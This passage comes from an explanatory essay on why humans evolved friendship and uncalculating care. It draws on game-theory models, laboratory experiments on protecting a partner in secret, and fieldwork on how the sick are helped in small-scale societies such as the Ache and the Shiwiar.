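Neither woman has to work any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues simulated thousands of populations, each starting with a random mix of strategies, in which more successful strategies became more common. Some populations ended with nobody helping. Others settled on helping without looking, under the conditions the formula predicts, as long as enough partners left people who looked. Looking might just feel wrong to the people in these populations.

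The envelope game differs from Frank's account of love, which requires people in love to be unable to leave later. Critics objected that someone could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. The game requires only that people cannot look at the costs without others noticing. This is a weaker assumption, since someone who is weighing the costs tends to hesitate or ask questions. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that people dislike it when a close friend repays a kindness at once because it implies that one of them has been keeping count.

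The model explains help during a crisis better than help during a permanent decline. Ruth's cancer could be the occasional large temptation that Maria never looks at. But if the illness permanently reduced w to 0.7, the relationship would be worth only 3.3 to Maria, less than the average temptation, and helping without looking would no longer be stable. Hoffman and colleagues therefore expect love to survive a single temptation but not a lasting change in how burdensome the relationship is or in the alternatives to it.

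In another version, Maria finds out by looking whether the relationship is likely to continue. People may then evolve not to check whether anyone is watching or whether they will meet again, so they help even when nobody could reward them. This explains some unseen kindness, but not Maria's secret payment of the rent, because to hide it she has to think carefully about what Ruth will find out.

### Is ignoring the cost the same as caring?

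Someone who visits every sick acquaintance because of a strict rule also ignores what she gives up to do it, and people might trust her without believing that she is fond of them. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a related model, in which observers use people's contributions to a joint effort to judge whether they will repay trust later. The results are the same however much the contributions benefit others, even if they benefit nobody. A reputation for being dependable can therefore evolve without concern for the people who depend on you.

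Hoffman and colleagues' discussion of politicians suggests a partial answer. Voters want a politician to think hard about how many people a war will kill, but not about how it will affect her chances of re-election. Similarly, Ruth wants Maria to pay close attention to what Ruth needs and very little to what Maria gives up by helping. If Maria followed a fixed rule, she would ignore what she gives up, but she might also ignore what Ruth needs. If she cares about Ruth, she is likely to notice what Ruth needs without dwelling on what she gives up.

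Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the theory in two economic game experiments. In one, participants chose whether to find out what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when other people could see how they made the decision. Other participants trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

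But this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one central result from each of 26 papers, including Jordan's. They designed each replication to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the original. Jordan's result did not replicate, with 1,826 observations compared with 735 in the original, and neither did 11 of the others. One failed replication does not refute the whole paper, and there is other evidence that observers prefer people who do not hesitate. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet immediately than of someone who paused first. It is less certain that people cooperate without calculating *in order to* look trustworthy.

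### When one mistake is much worse than the other

Motives might also be generous because people cannot be sure which relationships will last, as Andrew Delton and colleagues argued in 2011. They simulated pairs of players, some of whom would meet only once and others repeatedly. Each player had imperfect evidence about which kind of pair she was in. Over the generations, players evolved to cooperate even when the evidence suggested that they would never meet again. *Predictable and predictive emotions* argues more generally that people have always lived with the possibility that they will meet again, so a readiness to trust may benefit them overall even though it is sometimes a mistake.

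The donation game shows why. Let b = 3 and c = 1 as before, and let the chance of another round be 0.9 if the relationship is a repeated one. With a tit-for-tat partner, a player who helps can expect 20 units and one who always refuses gets 3. Mistaking a repeated relationship for a one-off therefore costs 17 units, while mistaking a one-off for a repeated relationship costs only 1. If q is the chance that the relationship is repeated, helping pays when

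17q > 1 − q,

which is true whenever q is above about 0.06. A player should help even if she is 90% sure that she will never see the other person again.

However, a player who calculated from the same evidence would also help. Zimmermann and Efferson made this objection in 2017, arguing that selection in such a model produces the behaviour of an unbiased, rational player. The model explains why people who seem too generous may not be making a mistake, but not why they would have a special motive to be generous.

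They also objected that Delton's players could not change their behaviour as they learned more. Suppose a player refuses in the first round and starts helping only if she meets the same partner again. With a tit-for-tat partner, she gets 3 in the first round, loses 1 in the second because the partner copies her first refusal, and from then on they help each other. Her expected total is 18.3, only 1.7 less than if she had helped from the start. Helping a stranger immediately is then worthwhile only if 1.7q is greater than 1 − q, which requires q to be above 0.37. The patient strategies in Graser's simulations, which begin with a refusal and reward partners who stay, also take advantage of how little a player loses by waiting.

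If Maria waits to see whether her dangerously ill friend Ruth recovers before deciding to help, Ruth may die. But Maria can start nursing her and still stop if the case turns out to be hopeless. This difference between the two mistakes explains why people stay with sick friends better than it explains why they are kind to strangers. However, someone who calculated the long-term benefits would stay too, so the case for a real motive has to rest on how caring affects other people and on how hard it is to calculate correctly.

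### How to measure the weight people give to others

In the bakery, a caring Maria gave Ruth's payoff a weight of one half. That weight is her welfare trade-off ratio towards Ruth, and the mind could store a motive to care as such a ratio. The ratio would rise when Maria discovered that Ruth was hard to replace, but Maria could use its current value without thinking about replacements.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio from a series of choices about money. For instance, Maria chooses between £60 for Ruth and a smaller amount for herself. If she lets Ruth have the £60 when her own alternative is £18, but takes the money when it is £30, her ratio is between 18/60 and 30/60, or roughly 0.4. The researcher can repeat the choices with £600 for Ruth. If Maria now switches between £180 and £300, her ratio seems fairly stable. Her ratio for someone she dislikes can be negative, if she would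 give up money to stop that person getting any.

These choices alone do not show why Maria gives Ruth that weight. If she expects Ruth to buy her dinner with the money, her ratio will be higher than her concern for Ruth justifies. Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing choices that Ruth will hear about with choices she never will. They can also change Maria's stake. If Maria learns that Ruth is about to emigrate for good, she should lower her ratio at once if she is calculating, but might lower it slowly or not at all if she cares about Ruth.

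A ratio also fits awkwardly with the idea of not looking, because applying one means comparing Ruth's gain with Maria's loss. But someone with a high enough ratio could safely look. If Maria opens the envelope in the game above and finds 12, taking it would bring her 7 units more than continuing the relationship and leave Ruth 10 units worse off. Maria will turn it down if her ratio is above 0.7. Caring a great deal and refusing to look can therefore lead to the same conduct, although Ruth can more easily observe whether Maria looks than how much she cares.

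### Is evolved care still altruistic?

A sceptic can accept everything above and still deny that Maria is an altruist. If her affection evolved because it made partners work harder and trust her more, then it exists to serve her. It also seems to vary with her interests. In Gelbart's studies, people loved their partners more when those partners would have been harder to replace. The sceptic may say that Maria is calculating after all, but isn't aware of it.

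Sober's point about parents answers this objection, because what causes a desire need not be what the desire is for. Maria may have become fond of Ruth because they lived in the same street, but that does not mean she is fond of the street. A change in circumstances can also weaken an affection that was never directed at those circumstances.

In principle, we can tell whether someone wants something for its own sake or only as a means, because people stop wanting a means when they learn that it no longer serves their end. Someone who wants coins for a parking meter stops wanting them when she hears that parking is free. If Maria wants Ruth to recover only for the sake of future benefits, she should stop wanting it when she learns that Ruth will move abroad after the treatment. If she still wants Ruth to recover, she wants it for its own sake.

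A sceptic might suggest that Maria stays to avoid guilt, or because helping makes her feel good. We can imagine offering her a pill that would remove the guilt and let her go home happy. If she only wants to avoid guilt, she should take it. If she refuses because Ruth would still be alone, guilt was not her only reason for staying. Nobody can run this experiment, and some people would surely take the pill.

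Hoffman and colleagues argue that selection can favour what they call authentic altruism. In their model, people who think only about the benefits to others earn more trust, and that trust can help them more than the resulting sacrifices harm them, even if a few die for others. A pretender would do worse, because others would notice her checking how much she stood to lose. But the model assumes that others can notice this, while a real person can weigh the sacrifice alone at night and say "of course" in the morning. If friends could do this reliably, selection would favour people who calculated in private and seemed spontaneous in public. The pretence would be hard to keep up for years with someone who knows you well, so sincere care is more likely to have evolved towards old friends than towards new ones.

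## Do people in experiments protect partners they cannot replace?

Researchers can use a laboratory game to give people a chance to help a partner in secret, and can vary what the helper stands to gain. Outside the laboratory, they have no way to record the favours that real friends hide from each other.

### A secret offer after five rounds

Pleasant and Barclay (2024), in *Mutual cooperation gives you a stake in your partner's welfare*, used such a game to test Barclay's prediction that secretly helping a cooperative partner benefits the helper if it keeps the partner available. In their first two experiments, pairs of strangers played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma online. Each player earned 4 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 cents and the other lost 2.

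Some players then received an offer that their partners would never hear about. In one condition, the partner had a 10% chance of "surviving" into the next round, and the player could pay a few cents (5 in the published screenshots) to raise that chance to 90%. If the partner did not survive, the game ended for both players. In the other condition, the player could pay a similar amount to add 7 cents to the partner's final earnings.

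Under the first offer, a player whose partner always cooperates can expect to gain 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents for each remaining round, so paying 5 cents is profitable if the player expects at least two more rounds. Under the second offer, the player never gets anything back. If people respond to their stake in a partner, they should accept the first offer more often than the second, but only when the partner has been cooperative.

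In the supplement to *Mutual cooperation gives you a stake in your partner’s welfare*, the researchers report how many players paid in the pairs at the two extremes:

| | Paid to keep the partner in the game | Paid to raise the partner's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, both always cooperated | 82% (27 of 33) | 53% (20 of 38) |
| Experiment 1, no mutual cooperation | 39% (11 of 28) | 33% (9 of 27) |
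| Experiment 2, both always cooperated | 95% (39 of 41) | 68% (28 of 41) |
| Experiment 2, no mutual cooperation | 53% (16 of 30) | 40% (10 of 25) |

Among pairs that had always cooperated, the type of offer made a difference of 29 percentage points in the first experiment and 27 in the second. Among pairs that had never cooperated, the differences were 6 and 13 points, which could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar when the researchers included pairs that had cooperated only some of the time and counted a pair as cooperative if both players had cooperated in at least three rounds.

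The theory also requires the difference to be larger in cooperative pairs than in uncooperative ones, and the evidence for this is weaker. A clear difference in one group and an unclear one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. When the researchers tested directly whether past cooperation changed the effect of the offer, they got p = .07 in the first experiment and p = .10 in the second. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if past cooperation did not change the effect, and researchers usually want it below .05.) The result was clear only when they combined the experiments (p = .007).

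That comparison makes the combined result look slightly stronger than it is. The values of .07 and .10 cover differences in either direction, while .007 covers only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The combined value is about .014 when calculated in the same way as the other two. This is still reasonable evidence, especially as the researchers registered their prediction in advance, but it would be good for another laboratory to repeat the experiment with more people.

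Only half of the participants could pay to help, and the researchers asked the rest what they would have done. With these hypothetical answers included, people in uncooperative pairs also preferred to keep their partner in the game. In the first experiment, 61% said yes to this offer and 40% to the other, and in the second, 75% and 46% did. The effect was still larger in cooperative pairs, but the preference in uncooperative pairs suggests that either people feel some stake in a partner who has let them down, perhaps because they hope for better, or the word "surviving" makes any partner's situation sound more serious.

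### Did cooperation create the stake?

The researchers could randomly assign the offer each player received, but not whether a pair cooperated. Generous people are more likely to end up in cooperative pairs, and they may also be more likely to help in secret. If so, the difference between cooperative and uncooperative pairs might have nothing to do with what happened during the game.

To check this, the researchers looked only at people who had cooperated in the first round, before they knew anything about their partner. By chance, some of them had a cooperative partner and others did not. In the first experiment, 83% of those who ended up in cooperative pairs paid to keep their partner in the game, compared with 53% of those in uncooperative pairs. In the second, it was 90% and 63%. When the help would only raise the partner's earnings, the gap was smaller, at 49% and 41% in the first experiment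 and 64% and 53% in the second. So people who had started out equally cooperative later treated their partners differently, mainly when they could lose the partner. They may still have differed in other ways, such as how quickly they forgave a defection.

Playing together also changed how people felt. After the game, participants rated statements such as "When my partner does well at something, I feel good." The more rounds in which both had cooperated, the more interdependent they felt, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.56 in the two experiments. Among people who had cooperated in the first round, those in cooperative pairs felt much more interdependent than those in uncooperative pairs. Within uncooperative pairs, whether someone had started by cooperating or defecting made little difference to how interdependent they felt.

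### Is it the partner's presence or the partner's welfare that matters?

Pleasant and Barclay conclude that a history of cooperation gives people a stake in their partner's good condition, but not in their partner's payoff. This follows from the model because an extra 7 cents doesn't make a partner more useful to the helper, but if the partner leaves the game, the helper loses all future cooperation with her. Similarly, Maria has a stake in Ruth's recovery but not in Ruth's winning a small lottery prize.

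However, many people helped without any stake. More than half of the players in always-cooperative pairs paid to raise their partner's earnings, although they could gain nothing from it. In the second experiment, some people played a gambling game alone, alongside a stranger playing a separate game. They could pay to keep the stranger in that game, which had no effect on their own, and 69% did. A stake might explain why the figure was higher, at 95%, among players who had always cooperated with their partner, but something else must explain most of the 69%.

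In each round of the gambling game, players could take a safe 4 cents or a gamble worth 4 cents on average, so an extra round was worth as much to the stranger as a round of mutual cooperation was to a partner. This makes it less likely that people protected their partners simply because keeping someone in the game benefits them.

But it does not quite rule out the possibility that players help because they care about their partners. Suppose a player's welfare trade-off ratio, the weight she gives her partner's welfare relative to her own, is 0.6. Adding 7 cents to the partner's earnings is then worth 4.2 cents to her, which is not enough to justify paying 5. If she expects five more rounds, keeping the partner in the game gives the partner an average of 16 cents, which is worth 9.6 cents to her. She should therefore pay to keep the partner in the game but not to add 7 cents to the partner's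 earnings, even if she never thinks about her own future earnings. If she cares less about strangers and uncooperative partners, she should be less willing to help them.

An experiment could separate these explanations by letting the player pay for her partner to continue with somebody else. The partner would gain just as much, but the player would have no stake in the partner's survival. If players who had cooperated with their partners still paid, they would probably be doing so for their partners' sake.

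Self-interest could also lead players who intend to defect to protect their partners, because they need somebody to defect against. In the second experiment, 17 of the 21 people who had defected in the first round and ended up in an uncooperative pair paid to keep their partner in the game. In the first experiment, 10 of 20 did, so the higher figure may well be chance. Even so, paying to protect a partner is not in itself a sign of friendship, because people can have a stake in someone they exploit.

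### What happens when a replacement is waiting?

The third experiment tested the effect of being irreplaceable. Before the secret offer, a third person played a single round with someone else. The researchers then told some players that this person would replace their partner if the partner did not survive. They also told these players whether the third person had cooperated or defected in that round. Other players had no replacement. As before, players could pay to raise their partner's chance of surviving from 10% to 90%.

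*Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* reports that people were less willing to save their partner when a cooperative replacement was available than when there was no replacement or only a bad one. They were also less likely to help an uncooperative partner when a cooperator was available instead. The model's inequality predicts this, since a replacement reduces the helper's loss only if it is worth having.

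This result is harder to explain by a fixed amount of concern for the partner. A partner who drops out loses just as much whether or not someone else can replace her, so the replacement should have made no difference to players who thought only about her loss and cared about her equally in every condition. Either players were considering their own prospects, or their welfare trade-off ratio towards her fell once they knew they could replace her. We cannot tell which from this experiment.

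A stranger who had cooperated once was enough to serve as a replacement, even though the partner might have cooperated five times. Real friends differ in many more ways than players who can only cooperate or defect, so a friend should be much harder to replace than a partner in this game. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how easily a newcomer could displace Ruth. A game partner also has no claim on anyone after the study ends, and players don't feel disloyal for losing one.

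### How much can a few cents tell us about friendship?

Using strangers gave Pleasant and Barclay more control. Real friends have shared memories, mutual acquaintances and years of favours, and a friend may always find out who helped her. Online, the researchers could make sure that the partner would never know and that nobody would gossip. People still paid, and paid more often when they had something to lose, so neither gratitude nor reputation among other players can explain the difference. Some participants may have wanted to look generous to the researchers, who could see every decision, but this applies to both offers, so it does not easily explain why players preferred one to the other.

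The study also shows that a stake can affect behaviour between players who have known each other for only five rounds and exchanged nothing but small amounts of money. If that is enough to make people protect a partner in secret, it is not surprising that they do so after years of friendship.

The main weakness is that participants could have worked out the best decision with simple arithmetic. Someone who has earned 4 cents a round with a partner can see why it might be worth paying 5 cents to keep her, even without an evolved psychology of friendship. The result supports the claim that people notice and act on their stake in others, but it does not show that affection evolved for this purpose or was involved at all.

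The sacrifices were also tiny. Someone who would pay 5 cents to save a game partner might not give up eight months and some of their savings, as Maria did. The rescued partner in the game also returned in perfect health, as in Barclay's model, whereas Ruth may never be as well as she was. A useful follow-up would be a version in which a rescued partner could only ever provide half as much as before.

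### Are people nicer to partners who can leave?

Barclay's model also predicts that people will usually help more in visible ways when it is easy to change partners. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates*, tested a closely related idea with 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan.

Their participants played a trust game. One player, the truster, starts with 100 points and can send any number of them to the other, the responder. The researchers triple whatever the truster sends, and the responder decides how much to return. The truster can then punish the responder by giving up 10 points to take 30 from them, up to five times. Participants played once in each role. Half knew in advance that they could change partners afterwards, and could keep their current partner only if that partner agreed. The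 other half expected to play with the same partner throughout.

Participants also answered questions about relational mobility, the opportunity people in a society have to form new relationships and leave old ones. For example, they rated how easily the people around them could meet new people or leave a group they disliked. Average scores are higher in the United States than in Japan.

In the first game, responders who thought that others could easily find new partners generally returned more points. This association was moderate (a standardised coefficient of 0.25) both in Japan and among Americans who knew that they could change partners, but there was no clear association among Americans who expected to keep the same partner. In both countries, participants who thought that others could easily leave also punished less. This made sense, because people did leave partners who treated them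 badly. Their odds of switching were about four and a half times higher when a partner had returned 20% instead of 50%, and about three times higher when the partner had punished them.

These findings concern the need to stay attractive to a partner. Arai and colleagues related people's behaviour to how easily others could leave, but a person's stake in a partner depends on how easily she could replace that partner. They also asked about participants' own opportunities, but the answers did not help predict how much participants returned or punished. The study supports the idea that people are more considerate when they could be abandoned, but it does not test whether they would protect a partner secretly.

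The partners were in fact computer programs, and participants received a fixed fee and only imagined that their points were worth money. Japanese responders were also more generous than Americans, which the theory would not predict, given that Japanese society is less mobile. Among Japanese responders, 30% returned at least 60% of the points, compared with 13% of Americans.

Perceived mobility also mattered much less once people had some experience with a partner. In the second game, they responded mostly to how that partner had treated them in the first. A person's view of how easily people move on may therefore affect how she treats a new acquaintance but be a poor guide to how she will treat a friend of ten years.

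### Do people who can easily find new friends care less about old ones?

If Barclay is right, people in mobile societies should help more in public but do less for a friend in secret. Surveys give some information about public help but almost none about secret help.

Thomson and colleagues (2018) measured relational mobility in 39 countries. Relationships were more fluid in the West and Latin America, and more stable and harder to form in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East. People in more mobile societies tended to trust others more. They also reported more intimacy, which seems to be evidence against the idea that mobility makes friendships shallow.

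*Relational Mobility Is Associated with Generalized Trust but not Intimacy* (Horita, Yamazaki and Tahara, 2025) re-examined the question with people from the United States and Japan. People who saw their society as more mobile were more trusting in general but not closer to their friends. Barclay regards this as tentative support for the model. It is only tentative because the model predicts that people in mobile societies will have less stake in their friends, whereas the study found no association between mobility and closeness rather than a negative one.

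Intimacy is also a poor measure of whether people would help a friend secretly. Psychologists often measure intimacy partly by how much people confide in each other, which a friend notices. Where friendships end easily, people may have to confide more to keep them. High intimacy in a mobile society could then be another visible investment, and people who confide a lot might still be reluctant to pay a friend's rent without telling her.

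Even the link with visible cooperation is uncertain. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* cites a meta-analysis that pooled experiments where cooperation affected participants' earnings, and people from more mobile societies did not contribute more. The paper's own comparison of countries also goes against the expected link. Different studies may measure different things, since a person can trust strangers without being especially generous to them.

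Another problem is how researchers measure mobility. According to *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?*, they had not attempted an objective measure, and instead asked people how much freedom those around them have to choose their relationships. A trusting person may assume that new friends are easy to find, so trust and reported mobility could be correlated even if mobility had no effect on trust. To test the prediction about hidden help, researchers could give people in different countries the same chance to help a real friend secretly, and record how often each person's social circle changes.

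### Does a lasting partner bring out altruism?

In *Coordinated decision-making boosts altruistic motivation*, Chennells, Woźniak and colleagues (2022) tested whether working repeatedly with the same person makes people more willing to give something up for them. In the first of two experiments, 52 people at the University of Warwick made a long series of choices, each after a partner had supposedly chosen a number of points. The participant could choose the same number, in which case both received it, or choose an alternative that left the partner with nothing. For example, the partner might have chosen 300 points while the alternative offered the participant 450.

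Each participant completed one block of trials with a single partner and another with a different partner on every trial. The partners were computer programs, but participants believed they were real people who would not learn the participant's choices until the end, when the researchers would pick one trial at random for payment. A partner therefore could not respond to generosity or selfishness during the game. Participants were still more likely to share with a constant partner, with odds about 1.5 times as high as with changing partners. The result was only just significant (p = .038), with a plausible range for the odds ratio of 1.02 to 2.37. In a further analysis, having a constant partner affected sharing only when the alternative was tempting.

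The second experiment reversed the roles, so that the partner could be selfish and 97 new participants had to decide whether to trust the partner or take a smaller, safe payment. Participants trusted a constant partner less, with odds about 0.7 times as high, which is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated coordination makes people think better of each other. Chennells and colleagues suggest that participants may have suspected a constant partner of trying to beat them, since the partner had power over their earnings and they had none over the partner's.

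The experiments suggest that people can become more generous to a regular partner without coming to expect more from that partner. This is hard to explain as an exchange of favours. It does not fit the theory of stakes perfectly either, because a constant partner would stay in the game whatever participants did. Perhaps people take repeated coordination as one sign that a relationship is worth looking after, so they become more generous even when generosity cannot protect it.

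However, Chennells and colleagues define "altruistic motivation" broadly, as any motivation to benefit someone else at a cost to oneself, which they say could include a sense of debt or commitment. A participant who felt awkward about repeatedly leaving the same person with nothing would count as altruistically motivated, even if she did not want that person's welfare for its own sake.

### Do friends keep track of favours?

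Research on real or hoped-for friendships better shows how people think about what they owe one another. In *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (1979), Clark and Mills distinguished two kinds of relationship. In an exchange relationship, people give a benefit because they have received one or expect one in return, while in a communal relationship they give because the other person needs something.

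In one of their experiments, young men helped a woman with a task, and she then either repaid them or simply thanked them. Some of the men believed she was married, and others believed she was single and keen to meet people. Repayment made the men like her more if they thought she was married, but less if they thought she was available. Presumably the men who hoped for a closer relationship took prompt repayment as a sign that she did not want one. But the men had only just met her, so the experiment shows what people want a close relationship to look like, which may differ from how they behave once they have one.

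Clark studied record-keeping more directly in 1984. Pairs of people took turns finding and circling number sequences in a grid, knowing they would share a reward for what they found. If they used pens of different colours, they could see afterwards who had found what. Strangers tended to choose a different colour from their partner's, while friends were less likely to do so.

Friends may still notice some imbalances. Ruth could ignore something as trivial as who found more numbers in a grid, yet remember for the rest of her life that Maria had stayed away from the hospital. The Wall Street Journal reports on research led by Bonnie Le about people with a strong communal orientation, who help without expecting repayment for each favour but still expect their friends to be there when they need them. Ayers and Aktipis (2025), in *Beyond transactions*, describe friendship as a way of pooling risks,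 in which nobody keeps track of who did what for whom. Each friend still needs some idea of whether the other would help in a crisis.

Friends with a large stake in each other would gain less from keeping careful accounts. In the earlier example, a secure friendship was worth 40 units. Missing out on a favour worth 3 units is a minor loss, and quarrelling over it could put the other 37 at risk. Two strangers who expect to meet only once more have much less to lose by insisting on fair shares. The larger stake would explain why friends stop counting small favours, but it also gives them a good reason to notice if the friendship stops being worth having.

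## Who gets help in illness and hardship in small-scale societies?

Tooby and Cosmides assumed that our ancestors often fell ill or hurt themselves badly, that many survived only because others fed them, and that helpers favoured people they could not replace. The closest present-day evidence comes from small communities that hunt, fish and garden for most of their food and have little access to doctors. Anthropologists know much more about how often people in these communities need help than about who gets it.

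### How often do people depend on others?

The Shiwiar, who number about 2,000, live in the rainforest of Ecuador and Peru. In 1994 and 1995, the anthropologist Lawrence Sugiyama collected the medical histories of 40 of them, which he describes in *Implications of Pathology Risk and Disability Care for Human Life History Evolution*. He examined nearly all of them, noted each scar and healed fracture, and asked how it had happened. He recorded 678 injuries and illnesses, 456 of them from before the person had children. Cuts were the most common, but some dangers were much more serious. When Sugiyama and Chacon surveyed 24 Shiwiar adults, 13 reported that a venomous snake had bitten them at least once.

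Sugiyama also asked 17 people in one village how long injuries and illnesses had disabled them, and checked the answers with their neighbours. About half had survived something that would probably have killed them without prolonged care (Sugiyama 2004, *Patterns of Shiwiar Health Insults Indicate That Provisioning During Health Crises Reduces Juvenile Mortality*). More than 80% were born after one of their parents had survived such a crisis, and would probably never have been born if nobody had looked after that parent.

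Seventeen people is a small sample, and Sugiyama had to judge what would have happened to them without care. The sample also includes only survivors, so anyone who died because the Shiwiar abandoned them with a broken leg would be missing from it. The study shows that care often saved lives, but not how often people failed to get it.

Other peoples in similar conditions are also often ill or injured. Gurven, Allen-Arave and colleagues (2000), in *It's a Wonderful Life*, cite a study in which the Efe, foragers in central Africa, complained of some ailment on more than a fifth of days. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, each person lost about three weeks of work a year to cuts from a bamboo-like cane. Shiwiar people use machetes and shotguns, and missionary planes give them some access to medicine, so their risks differ from those of our distant ancestors. But Sugiyama found that most of their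 serious childhood injuries and illnesses did not come directly from contact with the industrial world.

### What does a village lose when a hunter is hurt?

The Yora of Peru share some of their food, so one person's injury can leave many others with less to eat. Gurven and colleagues cite an estimate that illness or injury keeps Yora men from finding food on 8% of days, while *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population* gives an estimate of 11%. One hunter missed more than a month of hunting because of an infected arm.

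Sugiyama reports that a long injury to an average Yora hunter reduced the village's daily protein by 18% per person. An injury to the best hunter would have reduced it by about 37%. On these figures, the villagers stood to gain roughly twice as much meat from the best hunter's recovery as from an average hunter's.

However, a shared stake in someone's recovery may not be enough to make anyone help. If the best hunter feeds twenty people and falls ill, each of them would like him to recover but would prefer that someone else nurse him. In the inequality used earlier for Y and Z, p is only the difference that one more helper makes, and V − A is only that helper's own share of the meat. Gurven and colleagues similarly conclude from a model of food sharing that individuals have reason to help a sick person if their own contribution does enough good and they can expect enough from the patient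 after recovery. A close friend may meet these conditions more easily than a hunter who feeds the whole village, because much of what she provides goes to very few people.

Sugiyama and Chacon proposed that people whose skills are hard to replace, such as the best hunters, share meat partly to make sure that others will feed them when they cannot hunt. If so, the best hunters should be the most likely to get help. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology also cites fieldwork suggesting that foragers try to become irreplaceable by developing special talents that others value. This is one of the traits that Tooby and Cosmides predicted, but someone might become an expert toolmaker for the prestige and still get no better care when ill. The protein figures likewise show that Yora villagers had good reason to look after their best hunter, but not that they did so.

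### Who fed the sick Ache?

Gurven and colleagues tested whether Ache people in Paraguay who had been generous in good times received more when they were ill. The Ache lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. By the time of the study in 1998, they lived in permanent settlements but still spent up to a third of their time on foraging trips. The settlement in the study had 117 residents in 24 households.

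Over about five months, the researchers recorded 380 occasions when someone distributed food. They noted who obtained, gave and received the food, and weighed or counted the portions. They also asked 50 adults to recall the last time they were hurt badly enough to have to stay in bed, and to name everyone who had brought them food. Eleven could recall no recent case. The other 39 described illnesses, injuries and, in a few cases, childbirth. On average, each had received 3.3 items of food from 2.4 people, 1.7 of whom were not in the patient's immediate family.

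The Ache share so much that the researchers counted people as generous only if they gave away more than 87% of the food they obtained, which was the median. These people received more food, and from more helpers, than those who gave away less. How much food a person usually produced made little difference. The researchers then divided the 39 patients by both generosity and productivity, and compared how much food each group obtained and gave away:

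| | Number of people | Share kept | Food given to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, high producers | 7 | 4.8% | 68.8 kg |
| Generous, low producers | 12 | 5.5% | 10.1 kg |
| Less generous, high producers | 3 | 15.2% | 42.8 kg |
| Less generous, low producers | 17 | 31.0% | 3.8 kg |

The less generous high producers gave other people more than four times as much food as the generous low producers did, yet received less help when they were ill. They even received less help than the people who produced little and kept the most. But there were only three less generous high producers, so one unpopular person could have greatly affected the result. The comparison between all 19 generous people and all 20 less generous ones is more reliable.

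Two patients had been ill for much longer than the rest, one for two months and the other for four years. Both were generous, and each named nine helpers, more than any other patient. Leaving them out reduced the difference in help received between generous and less generous people but did not remove it. Generous people also received more help when the researchers allowed for the length of the illness.

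It is less certain that the generosity came before the help. Gurven and colleagues measured generosity over the whole study, but many of the illnesses had happened before it began, so people might have become generous because others had helped them or because they expected to fall ill again. They found no clear change in how much people shared after an illness, but only some of the patients had been ill during the study.

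### Did the helpers have a stake, read a signal or repay a debt?

If the Ache had helped others to protect their own food supply, they should have taken particular care of high producers, including the less generous ones. Losing a neighbour who gives away 42.8 kg would reduce that supply more than losing one who gives away 10.1 kg. The results therefore count against the simplest version of the stake explanation, that people value partners by how much food they provide. Other versions remain possible, because a poor hunter may be an irreplaceable friend for other reasons, and the researchers measured only food.

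Repaying people by the weight of what they had given would also have favoured the less generous high producers. But the Ache could have been repaying past generosity according to the share that each person gave up. For example, if Maria earns very little and gives Ruth half of it, Ruth may feel that she owes Maria more than she owes a rich acquaintance who gives her a larger sum.

Signalling, as in Barclay's model of the Martu, fits the results at least as well. Someone who gives away nearly everything she has shows that she highly values other people's welfare, even if she has little to give. Gurven and colleagues found some evidence that consistent sharing matters. Families who usually shared with several others at a time got more help than those who shared with fewer, while the total number of families they had fed over the study mattered less. Others can better predict how a reliably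 generous family will behave.

Gurven and colleagues compared each patient's general generosity with the total help received, so their results do not distinguish signalling from repayment. That would require knowing whether the people who brought food were people the patient had previously fed. Help from former recipients alone would suggest repayment, while help that also came from people who had merely seen the patient being generous would suggest that these observers were responding to a reputation. Gurven and colleagues suspect that the benefits of generosity come from both.

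Most of these illnesses were also too short to create a banker's paradox. The median patient was ill for three and a half days, and someone with a fever can usually return a meal the following week. Feeding her is more like holding out a branch to a drowning woman than like nursing Ruth through cancer. The patient who was ill for four years is much closer to Ruth's case, and had as many helpers as anyone in the study. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and a longer illness also gives more people time to help.

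### Can people insure each other without keeping accounts?

Among the Maasai, who herd cattle in Kenya and Tanzania, some people have a relationship called *osotua*, literally "umbilical cord". A herder may ask an osotua partner for animals only when he is in real need, and only for as many as he needs. The partner should give them if he can do so without endangering his own family. These need-based transfers create no debt, and the Maasai clearly distinguish them from ordinary loans, which the borrower must repay.

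Suppose two families each have 80 cattle and need at least 60 to live on. Each year, each family has a 10% chance of losing 30 animals to disease or theft, which would leave it below 60 if it had no help. If the two are osotua partners and only one loses animals, it will have 50 cattle and need 10 more, which its partner can spare. Neither family then falls below 60 unless both lose animals in the same year, which has a 1% chance of happening if their risks are independent. The arrangement provides much less protection if the main danger is a drought that affects everyone, because neither family will have animals to spare.

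Athena Aktipis, Lee Cronk and Rolando de Aguiar simulated the system in 2011, with pairs of herds that grew slowly and suffered occasional disasters. Herds lasted longer when their owners followed the need-based osotua rules than when they exchanged nothing. Later simulations compared these rules with account-keeping, in which herders may refuse to give again to someone who has not repaid earlier gifts. The osotua rules did better when conditions were volatile. A family that suffers two disasters in quick succession cannot repay the first gift before it needs a second, so a partner who insists on repayment will refuse the second.

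These simulations show that two families can both benefit from helping each other without keeping accounts, but they do not explain why a herder would follow the rules when he could keep his cattle, because the simulated herders had no choice. A real herder may give because he expects the same help when his own luck turns, which would be delayed reciprocity, or because he has a stake in his partner, whose loss would leave him without insurance. The arrangement also works best when the family in trouble can rebuild its herd. If one partner were permanently ruined, the other might have to keep giving for the rest of his life, and would again face the banker's paradox.

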